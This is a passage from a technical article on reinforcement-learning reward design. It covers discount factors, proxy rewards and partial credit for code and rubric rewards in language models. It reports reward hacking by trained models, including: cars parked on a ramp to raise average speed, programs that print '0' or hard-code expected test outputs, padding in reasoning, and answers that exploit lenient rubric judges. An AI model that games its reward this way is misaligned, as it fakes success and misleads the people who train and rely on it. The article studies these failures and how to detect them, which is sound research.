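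With 107 new trainers, the disadvantage of far-sightedness largely disappeared. Success was similar at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal all five times. The far-sighted agents had also learned more than how to follow one route. Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the shortest path and tested the agents that had succeeded five times. Nine of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99 still found the goal, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower factors. When agents started from each of ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99 reached the goal every time, although this may be because they had visited those squares more often during training.

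This success depended on an algorithm that updated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone replaced it with one that, like many practical algorithms, planned ahead only from the agent's current position. On the same continuous task with γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They attribute the slowdown to all value estimates starting at zero while most rewards were positive, which made visited places look better than unvisited ones. Making the task continuous removed the advantage of never finishing, but too much praise could still keep the agent near its starting point.

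### When a more capable agent does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, whereas Knox and Stone had varied how far ahead it looked. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting social distancing rules during an epidemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each proxy, they trained neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, then scored the policies on the true reward.

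| Task | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Led to low true reward? | Sudden drop as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
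| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed where cars join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. For example, if 19 cars drive at 20 metres per second while one stands still, the average is 19. If the last car merges and everyone slows to 18, the average is 18. The first arrangement therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though one car never arrives.

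A designer who tested only small networks would have had no reason to object to this proxy reward. It was just as wrong for those networks, but they had not learned the policy that exploited it. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions, and warn that extrapolating from smaller models would miss them.

Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the agent trained with too little weight on smooth movement improved on both rewards at first, but the true reward fell with further training. The table lists that proxy as harmless, so a proxy that seems harmless when the designer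 varies network size can still cause problems when training runs longer.

A strong correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes for each policy they checked, and it was negative only when average speed replaced commute time at the merge. A correlation describes the episodes a policy already produces, but optimisation can lead to behaviour outside them.

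Whether some of the five results count as failures depends on what one takes the true objective to be. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient who cared mainly about safety might not call this a failure, though the stopped cars are harder to defend.

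Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their three detectors measured how much a network's choices differed from those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 88% and another 45%, and each of the three scored below 60% on at least one task. The detectors measured only how unusual a policy was, and an unusual policy may be harmful or just better than the trusted one.

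### What an unnecessarily long horizon costs

Looking further ahead also has a drawback when the reward is correct. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated part of this drawback with a task that needs no foresight. At each step the agent sees a random handwritten digit and receives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, so the best discount factor is zero. Any higher value only adds the rewards for unrelated digits to the return.

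They set the discount factor according to a horizon length h, with

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1),

and varied h from 1 to 256, so that γ ranged from 0 to about 0.992. If the rewards for different digits are independent and equally variable, the later ones add noise with a variance of

γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h − 1)²/(4h)

times that of a single reward. This is zero at h = 1 and about 64 at h = 256. For long horizons, doubling h roughly doubles the noise, so the agent needs about twice as many samples to average it out.

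Hilton and colleagues wanted to know whether a longer horizon multiplies the cost of training by a fixed factor or makes larger models scale differently. Game scores are awkward for this purpose because reaching ten points may take some skill, while going on to twenty takes little more. They therefore measured a policy by the least computation that any model in the same family needs to reach its score. With this measure, the best model size N for a computing budget C follows a power law,

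N = aCᵇ.

In these experiments, changing the horizon mostly changed the coefficient a and left the exponent b about the same. A longer horizon therefore shifts the best model size by roughly the same proportion at every budget.

The same law held in simple video games and in a one-on-one version of Dota 2. In these games, the best model for a given budget was smaller than in image or language modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues believe this is because reinforcement learning tasks have longer horizons in some sense, but the games differ from language modelling in many other ways. They caution that their exponents are uncertain, because the learning-rate schedule was a compromise between different budgets and the runs with long horizons may not have trained for long enough for a clean measurement.

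In the digit task, a long horizon only adds noise, which averages out with more data. Most tasks also require the agent to estimate values several steps ahead, and errors in those estimates can compound.

### When a billion examples are not enough

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would let standard offline methods solve longer tasks. They used four simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards: moving eight cubes into place, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they recorded up to a billion steps of varied behaviour, about a thousand times as many as usual.

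Four standard methods were trained on between one million and one billion steps, with the same network size and number of updates. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes, even with a billion steps. On the other three tasks, performance often levelled off far below 100%.

The same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, so the data were not the obvious cause. Park and colleagues also tried nine changes to the best method on these smaller tasks, including networks 35 times larger, different architectures and five times as much training. Several helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the tasks as shortening the horizon.

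To find out why, they built a task much like the maze with twenty forks at the start of this article. The agent passes through a row of 256 to 4,096 states, each with one correct action out of two, and a mistake sends it back to the beginning. The data covered all states evenly, so exploration was not a problem, and there was no discounting. One agent updated each value estimate from the estimate for the next state. The other added up the actual rewards over 64 steps and used an estimate only for the state at the end, so a chain of 4,096 states needed 64 successive estimates instead of 4,096.

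The one-step agent's success fell faster than the other agent's as the chain got longer. Both agents' estimates fit their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A designer monitoring only the usual training error would have missed this difference. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped the one-step agent little or not at all.

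Park and colleagues then used the same idea on the robot tasks, with returns that covered 25 or 50 steps. They did not lower the discount factor, which stayed at 0.999. If each update adds an error of ε, one-step updates can accumulate a total of ε/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000ε. With 50-step returns, the limit is

ε/(1 − 0.999⁵⁰) ≈ 20ε.

One-step updates would need a discount factor of about 0.95 to achieve the same limit. A reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away would then be worth about 10⁻²², compared with 0.37 at γ = 0.999. Longer returns can therefore limit the errors without making the reward for a distant goal negligible.

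This change improved results on many of the tasks, with the network and training objective otherwise the same. For the eight cubes, the agent also needed two policies, one to choose an intermediate goal some steps ahead and another to choose the actions to reach it. Using two policies helped even when both simply imitated the recorded behaviour and used no rewards, so working out the right action for a distant goal is hard even without errors in value estimates.

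SHARSA, a new method that combines longer returns with two levels of policy, was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, counting a variant with extra low-level value estimates, but it did not master all of them. Long returns also have a drawback, because they measure what happened in the recordings. If the recorded robot wandered for 50 steps, the wandering counts against the first action. The method works best when the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches, which is more likely when they come from scripts that pick up cubes and press buttons competently than from an untrained agent.

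### Potentials and rewards written by models

When no formula describes progress, a trained model can estimate it. *Robo-Dopamine*, the 2025 paper on robotic manipulation, gives the robot a bonus based on a learned reward model and relies on the telescoping sum to keep the best policy unchanged. This guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate. Suppose a model rates progress in camera images from 0 to 1, and mistakenly gives 0.9 whenever the robot's arm hides the object. If the score itself is the reward, the robot earns 90 by hiding the object for 100 steps. If the score is a potential and there is no discounting, the robot earns 0.5 once for moving from a state with a score of 0.4 to one where its arm hides the object. It loses that 0.5 if it goes back, and a final potential of zero cancels any remaining gain when the episode ends.

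A model may score the same state differently each time, so the training program should query it once per visit and use that score both on arrival and on departure.

Language models can also write the reward as a program. Such a program might add a term for the distance to an object, another for grasping it and a penalty for jerky movement. Whether a person or a model wrote it, this sum doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the task remains the best. The designer can restore that guarantee by using the program's output as a potential and keeping the task's own reward. Alternatively, the designer can train agents on several candidate programs and keep the one whose agents do best on the true objective, as Sorg did with rewards for worms and fish. This may find a more useful reward than any potential, but the result is only as reliable as the measurement of the true objective, and each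 candidate requires a full training run.

The two approaches also differ in speed. A reward program takes almost no time to run once the model has written it, while a model that scores images has to process every new state. If a simulator takes 1 millisecond per step and the model takes 50, each training step takes 51 times as long, so the potential saves time only if it reduces the number of steps by more than that factor. On a physical robot, where a step may take a tenth of a second or more, the same model would lengthen each step by at most 50%.

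## Experiments with language models: partial credit against all-or-nothing rewards

Reinforcement learning for language models usually gives one reward per answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each token counts as an action, the reward is typically zero until the answer ends, and the discount factor is commonly 1. A program checks the final result in mathematics, or runs the answer against a set of tests in programming. Designers who find this reward too sparse can give partial credit for passing some of the tests, writing a program that at least runs, reasoning correctly in individual steps, or meeting items on a checklist.

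### What partial credit does inside a group

GRPO, described earlier, compares a group of answers to one problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

With a binary reward, if no program in a group passes every test, all the rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 programs per group, this happens in 85% of groups. At 10%, it still happens in about 19%.

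Using the pass rate as the reward gives the model an update even when no program in the group passes every test. Suppose four programs have pass rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

Whether the update helps depends on the programs. The one that scored 0.9 might try every possibility and run out of time on the largest inputs, while the one that scored 0.1 might use the right algorithm but start counting at 1 instead of 0. The update would then make the program that needs rewriting more likely and the one that needs a single fix less likely.

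Adding a correct program to the group doesn't fully repair this, as the next table shows.

| Program | Pass rate | Advantage with pass-rate reward | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| Brute-force shortcut | 0.9 | 0.93 | −0.5 |
| Two ordinary failures | 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.5 |
| One fix from correct | 0.1 | −1.55 | −0.5 |

The binary reward makes the shortcut less likely, along with the other failures. The pass-rate reward reinforces the shortcut three quarters as strongly as the correct program.

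As with the prediction bonus that Wang tested, reducing partial credit may not weaken its effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The related algorithm RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group but doesn't divide, so small rewards cause small updates.

### Pass rate against binary reward

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 answers per problem. The scores below are percentages of the 403 test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the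 chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO and the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit when fully correct programs are rare.

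The DeepSeek model also learned to solve almost the same training problems with the two rewards. It solved 2,650 problems with both rewards and 774 with neither. It solved only 97 with just one of the rewards, 52 with one and 45 with the other. If partial credit had helped the model learn problems that were too hard with the binary reward, it should have solved a large majority of those 97 only with partial credit.

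Li and colleagues then tried two refinements on the same model. One gave more weight to harder tests, estimating difficulty from how often models of varying ability passed them. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the rest. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as the binary reward alone. Switching rewards avoided the loss on pass@16, but starting with the pass rate didn't lead to a better final model.

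A difference of one percentage point is about four test problems, and repeated runs can vary by more than that. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with the same group size and sampling temperature and got scores of 19.87, 21.58 and 23.00, so the pass@1 results are best read as a tie. On pass@16, the binary reward won all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. If the two rewards were equally good, one or the other would still win all four about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence at most that the binary reward is better.

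### Why the denser signal did not help

Li and colleagues found that 77.5% of groups with any variation in reward had at least three different reward values. They therefore ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass all the tests or none, which would make the pass rate nearly binary.

They then examined the direction of the updates. From an early stage of a pass-rate run, they collected 392 tasks that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, could solve but where none of the model's own 16 programs passed every test. They applied one small GRPO update per task and measured how it changed the probability that the model would write DeepSeek-R1's correct program. The probability barely changed, but it rose noticeably when they added a rewritten version of that program to the group with a reward of 1.

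Updating the model on one program at a time showed why. In many of the 20 groups plotted, some programs moved the model toward the correct solution and others moved it away, so their effects largely cancelled.

Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow or was fitted to the tests. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 tasks (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

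One of their examples closely resembles the brute-force case above. The task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers into one enormous integer and divided, which passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. It received a larger advantage than an attempt that was closer to a workable solution but passed fewer tests.

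This analysis measures progress toward one particular correct program. If an update made a different correct algorithm more likely, the analysis could miss it, and the judge might label attempts at that algorithm harmful. The near-zero updates explain why partial credit failed to help, but they can't explain why the pass-rate models did worse on pass@16, because a binary reward gives no update at all in these groups.

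### Correcting the weights of the tests

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame the way the pass rate counts tests. Most problems have many easy tests and few hard ones. On 53% of the problems in their training collection, Qwen3-8B passed over 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time before any training.

Suppose a problem has eight easy tests and two hard ones. Program P passes only the eight easy tests, and program Q passes six easy tests and both hard ones. Both have a pass rate of 0.8, although only Q has made progress on the difficult part.

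Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

w_j = exp(−αρ_j)/(N_j + δ),

where ρ_j is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test, N_j is a smoothed count of tests with a similar share, α sets how strongly the weights favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant. Dividing by N_j makes a cluster of similar tests count roughly as one. Leaving out the factor for difficulty, each easy test in the example has a weight of about 1/8 and each hard one 1/2. P then earns 1 and Q earns 6/8 + 1 = 1.75.

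Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the group's average, which easy tests inflate. That is not quite the right diagnosis, because every program in the group faces the same average. Before any division, the advantage is the sum over tests of

w_j × (p_j − ρ_j),

where p_j is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails. A test that every program passes contributes nothing, however large its weight. Easy tests do their damage when programs pass or fail them in clusters, so that one basic ability earns credit eight times over. The correction addresses that problem too.

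VeRPO adds a second advantage based on whether the final program passes every test, with a discount for each extra attempt. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat binary GRPO by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. With up to four attempts and feedback between them, the margin was 3.12 points on average and 8.83 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The next table shows the four-attempt results when Wang and colleagues changed one part at a time.

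| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Raw pass rate only | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weights only | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| VeRPO's test weights only | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's outcome term only | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Outcome term and raw pass rate | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Outcome term and difficulty weights | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 |

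The gain of 8.83 points on Codeforces has several sources. VeRPO's outcome term, which gives no partial credit, already accounts for 3.07. Adding the raw pass rate brings another 1.07, and replacing it with VeRPO's weights brings the remaining 4.69. So about half of the headline gain comes from the corrected weights. (Wang and colleagues write that difficulty weights alone did worse than binary GRPO on the harder benchmarks, but their own table shows them 3.62 points ahead on Codeforces.)

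Although their conclusions differ, both research groups found that the raw pass rate, used alone, does no better than a binary reward. The failure of Li and colleagues' reweighted variant isn't strong evidence against VeRPO, because that variant favoured hard tests without correcting for the number of similar tests. VeRPO's largest gains also came in a setting with repeated attempts, which Li and colleagues didn't study.

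Deciding between them would require training the same model on the same single-attempt problems with a binary reward, the raw pass rate and VeRPO's weights. Every run would need the same normalisation and outcome term, and each would have to be repeated several times. A test that needs less compute would be to recompute the advantages in Li and colleagues' 392 groups using VeRPO's weights. If far fewer than 57.4% of the groups then favoured a harmful program over a helpful one, the weighting would be the main problem. Some improvement seems likely, because a brute-force program tends to fail the large tests that few other programs pass. But a nearly correct program that fails every test because of one small bug earns zero however the tests are weighted.

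### Credit for a program that merely runs

Some designers reward programs for running without an error as well as for passing tests. Passing a test is at least part of the task, but a program can run without an error even if it doesn't address the problem.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried partial credit while training Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a programming language with relatively little training data. A program that passed every test earned 1, and a program that finished without errors but printed the wrong output earned 0.2. The table compares the two runs that used this reward with the model trained on a binary reward.

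| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for a clean run, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for a clean run, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The average partial reward rose faster than the full reward during training. In the answers the researchers inspected, the model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". The researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed just the public tests, but models tended to hard-code the expected outputs. They dropped partial credit altogether.

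Part of the gap on LiveCodeBench could be variation between runs, since repeated runs without the partial reward scored as low as 19.87. The drop on Codeforces is much larger, but that set has only 105 problems.

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so a reward of 0.2 can produce as large an advantage as a reward of 1. Suppose 31 of the 32 programs in a group crash and earn 0, while one prints "0" and earns 0.2. Its advantage is about 5.6, the same as the only correct program in a group would get from a binary reward. Once all 32 programs print a constant, they all earn 0.2, and the updates stop. A correct program would still earn more, but a model that has learned to print constants is unlikely to write one.

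Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a longer ladder.

| What the program does | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

They rewarded output because about a quarter of the failing programs in their benchmark printed nothing, often because they computed a value but never displayed it. A binary reward gives that small mistake the same score as a syntax error.

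Sijwali and Saha don't calculate how much the ladder rewards giving up, but the calculation is simple. A program that prints "0" and passes no tests always earns 0.6. A real attempt that passes every test 30% of the time and otherwise crashes, earning 0.2, averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. It would have to succeed more than half the time to earn more than printing "0".

In the paper's benchmark, about 60% of failures printed the wrong output, 25% printed nothing, and the rest timed out, crashed or ran out of memory. If these three groups earn 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, the average failure earns 0.49, and an honest attempt earns more on average than the constant if it succeeds more than about 22% of the time. This estimate ignores syntax errors and credit for passing only some tests. The best model in the benchmark solved 14.3% of the problems, so the constant would have earned it more.

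The published experiment is too small to show whether this happens. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of its programs parsed. Two of the trained versions did worse, at 15% and 25%. A third, which had an extra phase of training, reached 60% and was the only one to pass any test, on a single problem. Sijwali and Saha did not compare these results with a binary reward. The reported average rewards also don't match the ladder. The total reward is 0.6 times the functional reward plus 0.4 times a security score, which was perfect for every program. With 45% of programs parsing, the average should be at least 0.454, but the paper gives 0.40. The paper calls the work a pilot study and lists larger tests and a binary comparison as next steps.

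Rewards for the form of an answer can fail in the same way. *Chart-RVR* (2025), on training models to read charts, describes a reward for longer reasoning that some models earned by padding with blank lines or repeated text. Training could then collapse permanently, because the padding maximised the reward. The remedy was to raise the length target gradually.

Partial credit also helps little when the model already succeeds often. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) started from an agent for computer-security tasks that succeeded in 76% of test runs. Training on the outcome alone raised this to 88%, and four different rewards all peaked between 87% and 90%. Adding a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered success at the end of training by 8 points in both comparisons, and the agents often tried familiar methods before they had any evidence for them. With 100 test runs per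 score, either drop alone could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for both.

### Credit for reasoning steps

In mathematics, a process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. One large dataset for training such models has about 800,000 human judgments but covers only 12,000 problems. To avoid the expense of human labeling, developers can estimate a step's value by finishing the solution several times from that point, as Singh and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues cite research that found these estimates were often worse than human labels.

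How the designer combines the judgments matters as much as their accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives each step a reward equal to the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. If the designer adds these rewards, ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct total −0.51, while a single step that is 70% likely to be correct gets a higher reward, −0.36. The model can gain by skipping its reasoning and writing one doubtful step. The textbook also warns that a process reward model may reward steps that merely look plausible, so the language model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

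Averaging creates the opposite incentive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested several formulas, including

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps/all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 if the process reward model accepts the whole solution. Suppose a rejected solution has four steps, three of them correct. It earns 0.3. If the model adds 16 trivially true steps, it earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, with the error still in place.

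Their best result used only the process reward model's verdict, given after it explained its judgment of every step, instead of this formula. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. The same model averaged 43.9% when it was rewarded for matching the known final answer, and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The reward model was not given the correct answers. Its training labels came from a larger model that checked each solution 16 times, with a majority vote on every step.

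This is good evidence that judging steps can improve a reward, but it isn't evidence for partial credit, because the language model still received 0 or 1. An answer check would accept a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, but a verdict based on the steps can reject it. Some of the measured gain is fragile, because two of the six benchmarks have 30 problems each and the improvement on each was a single problem. Rahman and colleagues also had to guard against exploitation by giving zero to any solution that didn't contain exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

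A designer can limit such exploitation by making credit for steps conditional on the result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation that makes the reward for reasoning depend on how the program runs. If only correct programs qualify, persuasive reasoning adds no reward to a failed program. But the rewards in a group with no correct program are then all zero, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

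Potential-based bonuses aren't an easy fix, because they cancel when summed over a whole answer unless the final potentials differ between answers. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds this sum to each answer's reward and reports large gains, but any effect must come from the final potentials.

### Credit for items on a rubric

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question, and have another language model decide which criteria the answer meets. If every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A medical answer might get 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for recommending a follow-up. An answer that does only the first two earns a reward of 0.8.

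In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GRPO. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. The researchers checked the judges by having three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers with the same rubrics.

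Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21% throughout | Between 19% and 28% throughout |

Before training began, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly accepted only about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. The share of wrong acceptances was much higher among newly accepted criteria because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. With this judge, the training reward kept rising while the scores given by stronger models levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter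 of its gain by step 450. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical questions.

In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly accepted cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer supplied only some of them. A criterion such as "names the drug and gives the dose" is meant to be all-or-nothing, but a lenient judge gives full credit to an answer that only names the drug. Splitting it into two criteria would make the partial credit explicit and leave less to the judge's discretion.

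*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality plus bias plus random noise. This helps explain why reward hacking grows during training. Noise favours different answers each time and averages out, but a bias toward long or confident answers favours the same kind of answer in every update. GRPO can amplify the bias when the answers in a group are about equally good, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

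A model's accuracy can fall without any sign of it in the training reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a run in which the reward for the model's behaviour stayed at about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected that answers were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, and they concluded that the reward was at fault.

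Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not require a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as long as the model is learning to meet the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the stronger models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing midway through training.

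Other proposals change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. It also describes an earlier method, Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the exploitation to ambiguous and incomplete criteria, and suggests detecting it by comparing rubric scores with human preferences.

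A better judge can't make up for what the rubric omits. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in training, strong models preferred the trained model's answers only when they graded with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present. Its answers were longer and made more claims, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

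## Experiments with language models: discounting and shorter horizons

Language models usually train with γ = 1, even though an answer may run to thousands of tokens. The only reward comes at the end, so there are no later, unrelated rewards whose noise a lower γ could remove. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average undiscounted return also equals the model's accuracy.

Discount factors that work well for simulated robots would nearly erase the reward for a correct answer if applied at every token. The table shows how much of the reward would remain.

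| Discount factor per token | Answer of 1,000 tokens | Answer of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | Practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

When a model acts in several turns, for example by browsing a website, designers can discount per turn instead of per token. A turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds. Suppose one agent finishes a task in 20 turns of 500 tokens and another in 5 turns of 2,000 tokens. With γ = 0.9999 per token, both keep 37% of the reward because both write 10,000 tokens. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the first keeps 36% and the second 77%. Per-turn discounting penalises frequent interaction but, unlike per-token discounting, doesn't penalise long reasoning within a turn.

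### Discounting as a preference for short answers

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used per-token discounting to shorten models' reasoning on mathematics problems. Their reward for an answer is

R = γᴷ × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + formatting reward,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The final answer and the tags around it don't count toward K, and the formatting reward keeps its full size. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from the end of a long number.

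Every token in the answer gets credit for the same discounted reward, so the first reasoning step counts as much as the last. This matches the correct discounted policy gradient. At step t, a reward K steps from the start is discounted by a factor of γᴷ⁻ᵗ, and multiplying by γᵗ, a factor most code omits, gives γᴷ at every step.

In most of the earlier examples, discounting departed from what the designer wanted. Here brevity is part of the goal, because long answers cost money and take time. Shorter answers also make training cheaper, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

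The danger is that the model gives up accuracy to save tokens. For γ close to 1, the expected discounted reward of a policy is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is its accuracy and L is the average length of its correct answers. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks until it only decides between policies that are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, some threshold below 1 exists above which the best discounted policy has the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. (This is Blackwell optimality again, applied to a restricted set of policies.)

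Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 2,000 reasoning tokens, and another is right 85% of the time with 500. At γ = 0.99999 their discounted rewards are 0.882 and 0.846, so training favours the more accurate policy. At γ = 0.9999 they are 0.737 and 0.809, so training favours the shorter one. The two rewards are equal at about γ = 0.99996, which would count as almost no discounting in robotics.

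A designer can't use the theorem to find the threshold. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a bound on how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be, but for a deterministic task with ten states and one starting point, it guarantees that γ is safe only within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. They recommend trying different values and keeping the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy. The same γ applies to every problem, so it must meet the highest threshold among them.

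The next table gives some of their results. "Undiscounted" means γ = 1, and the lengths are averages over all answers.

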